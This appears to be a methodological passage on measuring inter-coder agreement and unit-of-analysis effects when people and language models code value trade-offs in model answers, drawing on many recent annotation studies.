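Fromm, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews*, studied a task much like marking reasons for two competing values. Graduate students read 77 reviews of computer science papers and marked passages that argued for or against acceptance. Three students independently marked each review, and everything they left unmarked counted as non-argument.

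Full-text alpha was 0.568 and code alpha was 0.861. So when two students had marked the same text, they usually agreed on whether it argued for or against acceptance, but they agreed much less about which text contained an argument. Reporting only 0.861 would make the whole procedure look reliable, although 0.568 is below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Fromm and colleagues consider their annotations reliable enough for further experiments, partly because similar studies had comparable values. Those values suggest that the task is difficult, but they don't make the boundaries reproducible.

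*A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for students' reviews of each other's business models. Three native speakers marked claims and reasons in 50 reviews, and recorded which reasons supported or attacked each claim. They had 15 pages of guidelines and attended several training sessions and three workshops. Alpha was 0.57 for the claims and reasons and 0.49 for the links between them.

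Wambsganss and colleagues described this agreement as moderate and considered it satisfactory, so one annotator marked the other 950 reviews alone. With alpha at 0.57, another annotator might have divided many of those reviews differently. A researcher who relies on one coder for most of a set of model answers would have the same problem. A second person could mark a random sample of the later answers to check whether agreement had improved.

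The published values show that training and long guidelines may not be enough to get coders to agree on unit boundaries. Both studies used texts written by people, so the values are not useful for predicting agreement on model answers.

### Choosing a measure

The appropriate measure depends on how coders divided the answers and what the researcher wants to claim.

| Coding task | Measure |
|---|---|
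| Code segments fixed in advance | Ordinary alpha |
| Mark relevant text, to find out how much there is | Relevance alpha |
| Mark text for several values, to compare how much each receives | Full-text alpha, with code alpha reported separately |
| Pick out separate trade-offs or pieces of advice | Whole-unit alpha, with code alpha reported separately |
| Mark units that may overlap, or match passages that don't touch | Gamma, with gamma-cat for the codes |
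| Divide the whole answer into consecutive passages | Whole-unit alpha or gamma, with a boundary-distance measure to describe the errors |

For most studies of value trade-offs, whole-unit alpha is the best default because it penalises coders for splitting or merging pieces of advice. Researchers should calculate it once with codes and once without. In Krippendorff's example, alpha was 0.488 with codes and 0.515 without, so most of the disagreement was about the units themselves. A much larger gap would suggest revising the definitions of the codes before the boundary rules.

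One answer contains too few units for a useful estimate of agreement, so researchers can place many answers end to end and analyse them as one text, as long as no unit crosses from one answer into the next. Mathet's program estimates a confidence interval by resampling the units. In the manual's example, a textbook case 76 units long, the 95 per cent interval for full-text alpha ran from 0.251 to 0.532. With an interval this wide, researchers can't tell whether a small change to the boundary rules improved agreement.

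*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. It found that papers often report agreement values without interpreting them, and that the samples are often too small for sound conclusions. A study that reports boundary agreement should therefore name the exact coefficient, since "alpha = 0.57" could refer to several of the measures above. It should also give the number of coders and answers, the confidence interval, and whether lengths are in words or segments. A few passages that coders marked differently would show readers whether the coders disagreed only about headings and caveats, or also about the conditions that determine which value takes priority.

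## Measuring whether human and model coders agree on the codes

When researchers fix the units before coding starts, coders can disagree only about which codes to apply. A single alpha for those codes doesn't show which decisions caused the disagreement, or whether a language model could make those decisions as well as a person.

### Where people disagree about values

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues measured agreement between physicians on 50 written clinical dilemmas. Each case offers two recommendations. The physicians recorded whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Every case therefore had the same eight units. Two or three of the eight physicians coded each case, without seeing the others'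 codes.

Pairs of physicians gave the same code 59.0 per cent of the time, and alpha was 0.527. In 83 per cent of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other didn't. So out of every 100 comparisons, the physicians agreed in about 59, disagreed about whether the recommendation affected the value in about 34, and chose opposite directions in only about 7.

This alpha treats the codes as a scale from "violates" through "neutral" to "promotes", so a disagreement involving "neutral" counts as small. If the physicians used the three codes equally often, alpha for unordered categories would be just under 0.4. The physicians had helped to write or approve the original cases, so physicians new to the material might agree less.

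Chandak and colleagues use these codes to infer from a model's choices which values it puts first. When they replaced the original codes with the physicians' new ones, the top value stayed the same for only 6 of 12 models, and all four values kept their order for only 2. The ranking of models by how closely they resembled a panel of 25 physicians changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Codes this unreliable may be good enough to compare models, but not to claim that a particular model puts autonomy first.

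The recommendation was much easier to code. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, identified the same recommendation as a human reviewer in all 50 free-text answers it read. With only 50 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. These answers also had to choose one of two options, whereas the answer about the father who still drives recommends different actions depending on what he does.

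In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) found a similar pattern in literary judgments. They had language models choose which of two passages better matched a given style and explain why. Two researchers then separately coded 98 pairs of explanations, recording which of six criteria each explanation used and whether it used each one to praise or criticise each passage.

| Criterion | Kappa for whether the explanation mentions it |
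|---|---|
| Formal rules, such as metre | 0.71 |
| Word choice and sound | 0.71 |
| Clarity | 0.70 |
| Fit with the genre | 0.49 |
| Natural voice | 0.34 |
| Novelty | 0.27 |

Kappa for praise or criticism was between 0.88 and 0.96, but this covers only the cases where both researchers had found the criterion, which leaves out the doubtful ones.

Haverals and Martin point out that kappa can understate agreement on rarely used codes, and that the two researchers gave the same answer on natural voice and novelty in 71 to 74 per cent of cases. But percentages like these can come largely from cases where neither researcher finds the criterion. If each researcher finds a criterion in 28 of 100 explanations and they agree on 72 of them, then both find it in 14, only one finds it in 28, and neither finds it in 58. Kappa is about 0.31, and the researchers agree on only a third of the 42 explanations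 in which at least one of them finds the criterion.

Both studies suggest that people coding values will disagree mainly about whether a value is present. In the answer about the father, coders who notice his wish for secrecy will probably agree that segment 10 goes against it. They are more likely to disagree about whether segment 9, the advice to ask him to take an eye test, involves autonomy.

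Missing a value matters more when coding trade-offs than when counting values, because coders must notice both values to record a trade-off. If a coder notices each value in 80 per cent of the passages that contain it, and the omissions are independent, the coder will notice both in 64 per cent of the passages that contain both. The manual should therefore state how explicit a value must be before coders record it. Researchers should also report agreement on presence separately from agreement on direction.

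### Alpha for sets of codes

A passage can involve several values, so a coder may record a set of codes. If alpha treats every set as a separate category, "safety and autonomy" differs from "safety" as much as it differs from "loyalty". MASI distance, which the computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2006, takes partial matches into account. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, give it in this form:

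distance = 1 − (number of codes both coders gave / number of codes either coder gave) × weight

The weight is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if the sets only partly overlap, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two empty sets have a distance of 0.

| Coder A | Coder B | Shared codes / all codes | Weight | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, autonomy | Safety, autonomy | 2/2 | 1 | 0 |
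| Safety, autonomy | Safety | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Safety, autonomy | Safety, loyalty | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| Autonomy | Safety | 0/2 | 0 | 1 |

Alpha uses these distances in place of simple mismatches. Suppose two coders both record autonomy for segment 5, safety for segment 8 and no value for segment 11. For the joined unit 9–10, coder A records safety and autonomy, and coder B records only safety. The average distance between the two coders over the four units is 0.67/4, or about 0.17. The average distance between any two of the eight recorded sets is about 0.76, so alpha is 1 − 0.17/0.76, or about 0.78. If any difference between sets counted as a full mismatch, alpha would be about 0.70.

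Partial credit is reasonable in a study of which values answers mention. It is less suitable for trade-offs, because coder B has missed the value that lost and so has recorded no trade-off. Sets also don't record which value won. If one coder thinks safety outweighs autonomy and the other thinks the opposite, both record the same two values, and the distance is 0. A study of trade-offs should therefore calculate alpha for each value and for the ranking, and use MASI distance only as an overall summary.

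### What rare codes do to alpha

Alpha can be low for a rare code even when coders nearly always agree, as in Lombard and colleagues' illustration. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, three people agreed 90 per cent of the time on whether texts dealt with commercial issues and 88 per cent of the time on whether they dealt with fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.372 for commercial issues and 0.734 for fiscal policy. Fewer than 14 per cent of the labels for commercial issues were positive.

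Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, report the same effect. They had three language models label 1,126 arguments by how each supports its conclusion, such as by inference, analogy or contradiction. Alpha was 0.748 for mathematical arguments but only 0.551 for legal ones, where "inference" was the usual label for 83.5 per cent of the arguments.

Soares de Lima and colleagues warn against concluding that the models coded legal arguments less reliably, since the labels matched most often in the kinds of text where "inference" dominated. They are right that a low alpha doesn't prove careless coding. But the high raw agreement is also weak evidence of reliable coding, because the legal arguments contained few cases that tested whether the models could distinguish inference from other codes.

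Alpha for a rare code can also depend on a few decisions. Suppose two coders look for "autonomy outweighs safety" in 100 answers. Both find it in the same three answers, and each finds it in two more that the other rejects. They agree on 96 answers, and alpha is about 0.58. If one coder changes a single "no" to match the other's "yes", alpha rises to about 0.71, above Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

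Researchers should publish the counts used to calculate alpha, including how many answers both coders marked with the code and how many only one did. They can also test a rare code on an extra set of answers likely to contain it. They should report alpha for that set separately, because expected disagreement depends on how common the code is.

### Why uncertainty should be calculated by answer

Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of alpha by resampling. They draw units at random from the coded data, with repeats allowed, calculate alpha for the new sample, and do this 1,000 times or more. The spread of the alpha values gives a confidence interval. This method assumes that the units are independent, but segments of the same answer aren't.

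A standard approximation shows how much this matters:

effective number of units = number of units / (1 + (units per answer − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between disagreements in the same answer. With 50 answers of nine units each and an *r* of 0.3, the 450 units provide about as much information as 132 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignores this would be a little over half as wide as it should be.

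Researchers should resample whole answers, keeping all the units in each one together, and recalculate expected disagreement for every new sample. Tamme and colleagues originally resampled single units from interviews and held expected disagreement constant. They decided that the resulting intervals didn't account for similarities within interviews or for uncertainty about chance agreement, so they reported only the alphas. If a study includes several answers to each question, it should resample whole questions with all their answers, since answers to the same question are likely to raise the same difficulties.

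### How closely different models agree

Tamme and colleagues had eight language models write coding manuals and apply them to 668 interviews. An AI interviewer had questioned people from one organisation on six themes, such as AI training and employee engagement. The researchers kept each reply of up to 80 words whole and split longer ones at sentence breaks, which produced 13,166 units. Every model received the same units, so none of the disagreement between models came from dividing the text differently.

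For each theme, every model wrote its own manual from the same 15 interviews. It then coded all the units for that theme three times with its own manual and three times with a shared manual written by Claude Opus 4.8. This produced 48 manuals and 270 rounds of coding. The table gives averages over the six themes. The alphas measure agreement between a model's own three runs, using MASI distance.

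| Model | Codes in its own manual | Units coded with its own manual | Alpha, own manual | Alpha, shared manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 61% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 66% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
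| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

When the eight models used the shared manual, alpha between them averaged only about 0.69 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.72 across the themes. A researcher who ran Claude Fable 5 three times could report an alpha above 0.9 without learning that other models would code many of the same units differently.

The manuals differed too. On workload, Opus 4.8's manual had separate codes for working hours, causes of workload, protected time, stress and overall sustainability, while GPT-4.1's had only three, for workload intensity, setting priorities and switching between tasks. A study using GPT-4.1's manual couldn't report separately on working hours, however consistently the model applied the codes.

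Some features of the design may have affected the agreement figures. The models saw each reply without the interviewer's question, which could have made short replies hard to interpret. The researchers also treated a missing output as an empty set of codes, and two empty sets count as agreement. The models' settings also differed, and in a small test, reducing how much Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned raised alpha between its runs from 0.76 to 0.82.

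The audit shows how much the codes depend on the choice of model, but it does not show which model or manual was best, because no person coded the interviews.

### Why repeated runs aren't independent coders

A model that codes a unit three times is like one person who codes it on three different days, so agreement between the runs measures stability rather than replicability. The runs share the same training and can therefore all misread the manual in the same way.

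Stability is still worth measuring because some models aren't consistent from run to run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical instructions. For judging whether summaries were factually consistent with articles, alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. For choosing the better of two conversations, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. These models are older than most in the audit.

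Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off the random element in the models' output, so that a model would always give the same rating. This would make alpha between runs 1, but it didn't improve accuracy. The best model's accuracy on the summaries was 79.2 per cent, compared with an average of 79.4 per cent for single runs with the random element on. A majority vote of three runs reached 80.6 per cent. Taking a majority vote of repeated runs can therefore slightly improve a model's codes, even though the runs are not separate coders.

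Counting repeated runs of a model as separate coders can also inflate alpha. Soares de Lima and colleagues ran each of their three models three times and treated the results as nine independent judgements. Nine of the 36 possible pairs of judgements match two runs of the same model. If alpha were 0.84 within models and 0.69 between them, roughly as in the audit, pooling all nine judgements would give about 0.73. With two models and five runs each, it would be about 0.76, because a larger share of the pairs would come from the same model.

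Comparing different models is a better test, but the models can share biases. Haverals and Martin showed 13 models the same pairs of literary passages with correct authorship labels and with the labels swapped. The models chose the AI-written passage 29.8 per cent of the time under its true label and 64.1 per cent of the time when it was labelled as human-written. All 13 leaned towards the "human" label. Overall, swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people.

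Model coders that share a bias can agree closely and all be wrong. Researchers should therefore compare model codes with human codes, and avoid telling either kind of coder which model wrote an answer.

### Why studies of model coders reach different conclusions

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models can replace human coders. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, tested seven models on descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and concluded that models can't yet replace expert coders. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

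| | Goodall and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Six yes-or-no questions on whether people in a ritual sang, danced or moved in unison | One yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies |
| Texts | 567 excerpts, with a median length of 653 words | 100 texts for each study |
| Instructions | A short definition of each feature | A longer template with definitions and rules |
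| Human coders | Experts in pairs | Three doctoral students, without training or discussion |
| Agreement between people | Kappa 0.57 | Alpha 0.61 in the seven tasks with higher agreement, 0.28 in the others |
| Model result | Kappa 0.23 between models | Alpha 0.47 to 0.64 between models and people in the higher group, 0.29 to 0.44 in the lower group, leaving out the oldest model |

The 0.23 in the table measures agreement between models, while the figures from Nakamura and colleagues measure agreement between models and people. Two good models could each agree fairly well with a person and still disagree with a third, poor model.

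Goodall and colleagues included some weak coders. Two of the seven models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the smaller one answered "present" in nearly every case. A third, Perplexity Sonar, received only the ritual's name, its culture and the book's details, and had to rely on the web instead of the excerpt. If the average covers all seven models, 15 of the 21 pairs include at least one of these three.

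On a larger set of 115 ritual features, the best model reached an F1 score of only 0.41 against an expert's codes, so weak models don't fully explain the contrast. Model size alone can't explain it either, because Nakamura and colleagues found reasonable agreement for some models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

*Task.* Models did worse on features in the larger set that require interpretation, such as psychological discomfort, and on those with several possible codes. But the 0.23 comes from yes-or-no questions about visible behaviour, so the number of codes can't explain it. Some of these questions were still hard for people, whose kappa was 0.92 for singing but 0.25 for general movement.

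Longer texts made models more likely to report features that weren't there. On the larger set, an increase of one standard deviation in text length reduced the odds of correctly rejecting an absent feature by 42 per cent. People, by contrast, missed features more often than they invented them. Goodall and colleagues note that earlier studies with better results mostly used short texts, such as tweets and headlines.

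Goodall and colleagues gave no worked examples and suggest that a detailed manual might have helped. This is plausible, because a clearer manual improved agreement for most of the recent models that Nakamura and colleagues studied.

Nakamura and colleagues deliberately left the human coders untrained and gave them the same written instructions as the models. This makes the comparison fair, but it sets a lower standard than a trained team would. In the lower group of tasks, a model could match the human figure of 0.28 and still produce unusable codes.

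Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown. The contrast is still useful when planning a study of model answers. Asking a model which values appear anywhere in a long answer resembles the ritual task. Asking whether one numbered bullet supports safety, with a definition and examples, avoids several of that task's difficulties, but researchers must still test whether the model does it well.

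Repeated runs can help only a little in finding doubtful codes. In the ritual study, a model's code was correct 81 per cent of the time when at least 91 per cent of its ten runs agreed, and 68 per cent of the time when 50 per cent or fewer agreed. About 84 per cent of the correct codes were "absent", so a coder who always answered "absent" would have scored higher than 81 per cent.

### When a model marks the passages itself

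In all these comparisons, the researchers divided the texts before giving them to the models. Good agreement on such texts doesn't show that a model can find where a trade-off starts and ends in an undivided answer. Nikolaev and Papay's trained model, for example, matched fewer human codes when it also had to find the boundaries of party statements. In the ritual study, models reported features that were absent from long texts, so models may also mark passages that contain no trade-off.

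Researchers can ask models to quote their evidence. Haverals and Martin required coders to support every criterion they recorded with a short, exact quotation. A program can check that the quotation appears in the text, and a person can see which words the coder used as evidence. But the quotation may cover only part of the unit. In the answer about the father, a model could correctly quote "tell the doctor" as evidence for safety but leave out the condition that he first refuses the eye test.

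To test a model on this task, the researcher should have two people and the model mark the same undivided answers separately. They can then calculate whole-unit alpha for each pair of coders. If alpha is 0.70 between the people but 0.45 between each person and the model, people should set the units and the model should only code them.

### Testing a model coder

The following procedure keeps disagreements about codes separate from disagreements about units.

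1. Freeze the units. Number every unit, and give people and models the same units, manual and surrounding text. If the boundaries change later, repeat the test.
2. Draw a random sample of whole answers, for example 50. Have two people code them separately, using only the manual and without seeing any model codes.
3. Run each candidate model several times to measure stability, but use one run per model for comparisons with people and other models.
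4. Calculate alpha for each decision in the manual, both between the people and between each person and the model. Resample whole answers to estimate the uncertainty.
5. Read the disagreements, including those between the people.

People should choose their codes before they see the model's, because seeing the model's codes first would make them easier to accept. This may have happened with Huang and colleagues' reviewers. Chandak and colleagues had a model mark which values appear in sentences from medical advice. Two reviewers judged its codes justified in about 86 per cent of 1,119 sentences, and agreed with each other 92.7 per cent of the time. Neither figure shows which codes the reviewers would have chosen themselves.

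The comparison in step 4 may lead to different decisions for different codes, as in these invented results.

| Decision | Alpha between people | Average alpha between people and model | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the unit relevant? | 0.86 | 0.84 | Let the model code it |
| Does it involve autonomy? | 0.58 | 0.56 | Revise the manual and test everyone on new answers |
| Which value takes priority? | 0.81 | 0.55 | Have people code it, or test another model |

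In the autonomy row, the model is about as good as a person, but neither is reliable enough. An average over all three decisions would hide both this and the model's difficulty with priority.

The disagreements may also be mostly in one direction. Suppose the model assigns the safety code to 30 units where neither person did, and omits it from 5 where both did. Among the units on which the two people agree, the model's safety count is then 25 higher than theirs. Coding more answers wouldn't correct this, because the same bias would affect them too. The researcher should read the 30 units to find out whether the model applied the code too loosely or the people overlooked something.

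Some answers will still have more than one defensible reading. Nakamura and colleagues estimate how many by combining disagreement between models with a random sample that people review:

share of unclear answers = share on which models disagree in the full set + (share that people judge unclear in the sample − share on which models disagree in the sample)

Suppose models disagree on 60 of 300 answers, or 20 per cent. In a random sample of 50, they disagree on 10 (20 per cent), but people judge 13 (26 per cent) to be unclear. The estimated share of unclear answers is then 20 + (26 − 20), or 26 per cent. The lowest and highest possible shares of answers that favour safety are therefore 26 percentage points apart, rather than the 20 points estimated from model disagreement alone.

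## Testing whether the choice of unit changes the result

Even when coders agree on every unit and every code, the study's main finding can depend on how the researcher divided the answers. In the answer about the father who still drives, counting bullets puts autonomy ahead by three to two, but the advice in segments 9 and 10 favors safety if he refuses the eye test.

Suppose the model had written the three autonomy bullets as a single sentence: "He is an adult who makes his own medical decisions, he asked you to keep this private, and driving lets him shop and see friends without help." The answer would contain the same reasons and advice, but the count would be two for safety and one for autonomy.

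| Layout of the reasons | Autonomy | Safety | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bullets | 3 | 2 | Autonomy |
| Autonomy bullets merged | 1 | 2 | Safety |
| Both lists merged | 1 | 1 | Neither |

### How format and length bias comparisons between models

Each model tends to use the same layouts repeatedly, so these differences don't cancel out over a few hundred answers as they largely would if layout varied at random. If one model usually writes bullets and another writes paragraphs, the error keeps running in the same direction, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the error.

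In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) show how much such habits can affect a ranking. They analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. When they adjusted the ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th, although the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.985. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model keeps its place. The size of the effect may not carry over to value codes, because the votes measured users' preferences.

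*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns that longer responses give any pattern more chances to appear. Suppose each sentence has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning privacy, independently of the others. A 5-sentence answer will mention it 41 per cent of the time, and a 20-sentence answer 88 per cent of the time. A model that gives longer answers would therefore seem to care more about privacy, even if its sentences mention privacy no more often. Length may also affect the order in which values appear, so Nair and Wang fixed the number of arguments.

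Researchers can reduce these biases but not remove them. Dividing by the number of units corrects for overall length, but not for merging the bullets of only one value. Counting words corrects for merging, because autonomy has 30 of the 50 words in the five bullets and would keep about the same share if its three bullets were merged into one sentence. But a model that used twice as many words to make the same three points would raise autonomy's share from 60 to 75 per cent.

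#### Why reliable units don't remove the bias

A program will divide each version of the father's answer the same way every time. Two coders will probably code each of the three bullets as "autonomy", and the merged sentence too. Alpha could therefore be 1 for both versions, even though a different value has the highest count in each.

Merging bullets can also make coding harder. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a paper on coding evaluative language, reports that long sentences make coding difficult and that coders disagree when they focus on different meanings within one sentence. Answers from a model that writes long sentences could therefore have fewer units and less reliable codes.

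### Coding the same answers with three units

To test whether the unit matters, researchers can code the same answers by sentence or bullet, by list or paragraph, and as whole answers, changing nothing else. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a similar test in automated fact-checking, in which the researchers changed how their system split claims into parts but kept the language model, its sampling and the processing of its output the same. They could therefore attribute any change in accuracy to the splitting.

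When testing value codes, the researcher should use the same manual and context unit throughout. Coders should see the question and the whole answer in all three versions, although the usual two-pass procedure hides the advice at first. If sentence coders saw less text than whole-answer coders, the researcher couldn't tell whether the unit or the context had changed the codes. Each person should code a given answer with only one type of unit, so that earlier decisions don't carry over. A model coder needs a separate request for each type of unit.

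#### A worked example with two models

Suppose models P and Q each answer the same 100 questions about conflicts between autonomy and safety. Both models give safety a list of two bullets in every answer. P always gives autonomy a list of three bullets, while Q puts its reasons for autonomy in a one-sentence paragraph. In 20 of its answers, Q adds a second one-sentence paragraph for autonomy.

| Unit (invented figures) | What the percentage measures | Model P | Model Q | Favours autonomy more |
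|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence or bullet | Reasons that support autonomy | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 320 (38%) | P |
| List or paragraph | Reasons that support autonomy | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 220 (55%) | Q |
| Whole answer | Answers whose advice puts autonomy first | 30 of 100 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | Q |

The ranking of the models reverses between the first two rows, although the coders were looking for the same thing in the same answers. The ranking of the values also changes with the unit. For P, autonomy leads when coders count bullets, ties when they count lists, and trails in the advice. For Q, autonomy leads only when they count paragraphs.

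In the third row, the unit changes and the coders also record advice instead of reasons, so only the first two rows isolate the effect of the unit. The third row helps the researcher see whether counting reasons is a good guide to what the models recommend.

These results undermine the claim that P favours autonomy more, but they don't establish that Q does. If the answers are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the 12-point gap in the advice is roughly −1 to 25 points. Resampling by question would give a better interval, because both models answered the same questions.

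#### Combining codes into one result

Before comparing units, the researcher has to decide how to turn several codes into one result for an answer. Two sensible rules are to choose the value with the most units or to choose the value that the advice puts first. The researcher should write the rule down in advance, because coders who read a whole answer may follow a different rule without noticing.

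Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs of this in human labels for document summaries. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful to its source. They had five language models judge every sentence, then combined the judgements both by this strict rule and by averaging. In two of four collections, the human labels for whole summaries correlated better with the average than with the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

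Models judged the sentences, so model errors could explain part of the pattern. A reviewer therefore checked sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had accepted. Between 50 and 89 per cent of these sentences were unfaithful, depending on the collection. The people who labelled the summaries had apparently accepted some because they were mostly right.

A coder who reads the whole answer about the father could similarly judge it by the balance of the reasons, even if the manual says to judge it by the advice. The whole-answer code would then agree with the bullet count only because both measured emphasis. To detect this, the researcher can calculate each answer's result from the smaller units under both rules and check which set of results is closer to the whole-answer codes.

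### Rewriting answers in another format

Coding existing answers with different units can't show whether a model's format affected how its answers were coded, because format usually varies with other features. In the Compar:IA data, longer answers also tended to contain more bold text and lists, and Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't cleanly separate the effects of these features. A rewriting test avoids this problem by changing only the format.

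The researcher could take 50 answers from each model and rewrite every bulleted passage as prose and every prose passage as bullets. Each rewritten answer should keep the same reasons in the same order, the same advice and conditions, and as much of the original wording as possible. Another person should compare the two versions, because turning "tell the doctor if he refuses" into two bullets can easily lose the condition.

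As in the test of the context unit, different coders should code the two versions, and the researcher needs a control to see how much the codes vary for other reasons. Here the control is a third version that keeps the original format but changes the wording slightly.

The test is worth running even when the unit is the whole answer, because layout can influence a coder directly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five language models judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown (markup for headings, bullets and bold text). An unbiased judge would have called each pair a tie. Four of the models chose markdown more often than prose by 40 to 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 10.

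On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average, while the same four models chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Three of the models favoured longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. Soumik asked which answer was better, not which value each answer favoured, and used models from 2025 or earlier. But the results are still a good reason to run the rewriting test separately for human and model coders, since the two may react differently to the same layout.

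### Checking the codes against the advice

Researchers can check a set of answers for the mismatch between bullets and advice seen in the father's answer. One coder, who hasn't seen the other codes, records each recommended action, its condition and the value given lower priority. The researcher then compares this record with the value that has the most units. If the two agree in 85 of 100 answers from one model but only 55 of 100 from another, the counts aren't a fair basis for comparing the models.

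This check relies on the manual's distinction between supporting, opposing and merely mentioning a value. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) scores these as +1, −1 and 0 respectively. Agreement between two people, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for whether a value was present and 0.81 when they also coded its direction.

Rakshit and colleagues used this scheme to compare the reasoning that GPT-4o wrote before advising a user with the advice itself. Values such as power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security was more likely to appear in both. Similarly, some values could appear in the reasons at the beginning of an answer but not in the recommendation at the end.

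A mismatch doesn't always mean a coder made a mistake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses advice deliberately written to recommend the option one value favours while arguing for it from the competing value. A model could do the same for the father: "Tell the doctor now, because a crash would cost him far more of his independence than an eye test." The reason appeals to autonomy, but the action overrides his wish for secrecy. A bullet code of "autonomy" and an advice code of "safety outweighs autonomy" would both be right. Researchers can mix a few invented answers like this with the real ones to check whether coders distinguish reasons from actions.

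### What each outcome would mean

When the results differ between units, the researcher should first check whether the effect changed direction or only size. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) makes this distinction for analyses that replace reference codes with a language model's codes. A sign error occurs when the reference codes and the model's codes both produce a statistically significant difference, but in opposite directions, and a size error occurs when the direction is the same but the estimates differ. A comparison of two units has no reference codes, so the researcher has to judge which unit fits the claim.

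| Outcome | What it suggests | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|
| All units give the same rankings, and rewriting doesn't change them | Neither the units tested nor the format accounts for the result | The main finding, if the codes are also valid |
| The direction stays the same but the size changes | The choice of unit affects how strong the preference looks | The direction, with a range for the size |
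| The model ranking stays the same but many answers change their leading value | Errors in individual answers offset each other | A comparison of the models, but not results for single answers |
| Rewriting reverses the ranking by bullets but not by whole answers | The bullet count partly measures layout | The whole-answer result |
| Rewriting changes the whole-answer codes | The coder responds to layout, or the rewriting changed the content | Nothing until the researcher has found out which |
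| The reasons favour one value and the advice favours another | Emphasis and recommendation differ | Both results, reported separately |

The result from coding whole answers shouldn't automatically take precedence over results from smaller units. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that a large unit containing irrelevant material can mislead both people and models, and suggests coding a summary or structured outline instead. When coding trade-offs, however, a summary can omit the condition on the advice. Giving coders the complete passage of advice in its original words is a safer way to shorten the text.

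### Recent studies that varied the unit

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, coded values in 2,865 news articles at four levels: single events, two kinds of linked events, and whole articles. In a sample of 192 articles, they compared the values coded for each larger unit with all the values coded for the single events inside it. The article codes included over 96 per cent of the single-event values, and about a fifth of the article codes matched none of those values. The codes for linked events included less than half of the values coded for the single events inside them.

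A researcher who counted values in these articles would get different lists at different levels. Part of the difference comes from the procedure, because the article codes were more likely to include values from several events. Language models produced most of the codes, and people settled only 9 per cent.

The best model coder also depended on the unit. Among models without further training for the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score on whole articles, with 53.4 out of 100 against 47.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus led on single events, with 46.7 against 45.5 for Gemini. The second gap is small, but the change in ranking suggests that researchers should test a model coder on the unit they plan to use.

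Changing the unit can also turn close agreement into a clear difference. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 look for three topics in 23 interviews and compared its results with the published coding. The table shows a range where the two runs differed.

| Topic | Interviews: model | Interviews: published | Mentions: model | Mentions: published |
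|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and metadata | 10 | 9 | 17–19 | 11 |
| Ethics review boards | 21 | 22 | 43–44 | 33 |
| Consent procedures | 15 | 15 | 40–41 | 28 |

The model's totals are almost the same as the original coder's when counted by interview, but 30 to 73 per cent higher when counted by mention. The model may have found passages that the original coder missed, or split long passages into several mentions. Lu and colleagues kept the quotations behind every count, so a researcher could read them to find out. The two coders may also have chosen different interviews, even though their interview totals are similar.

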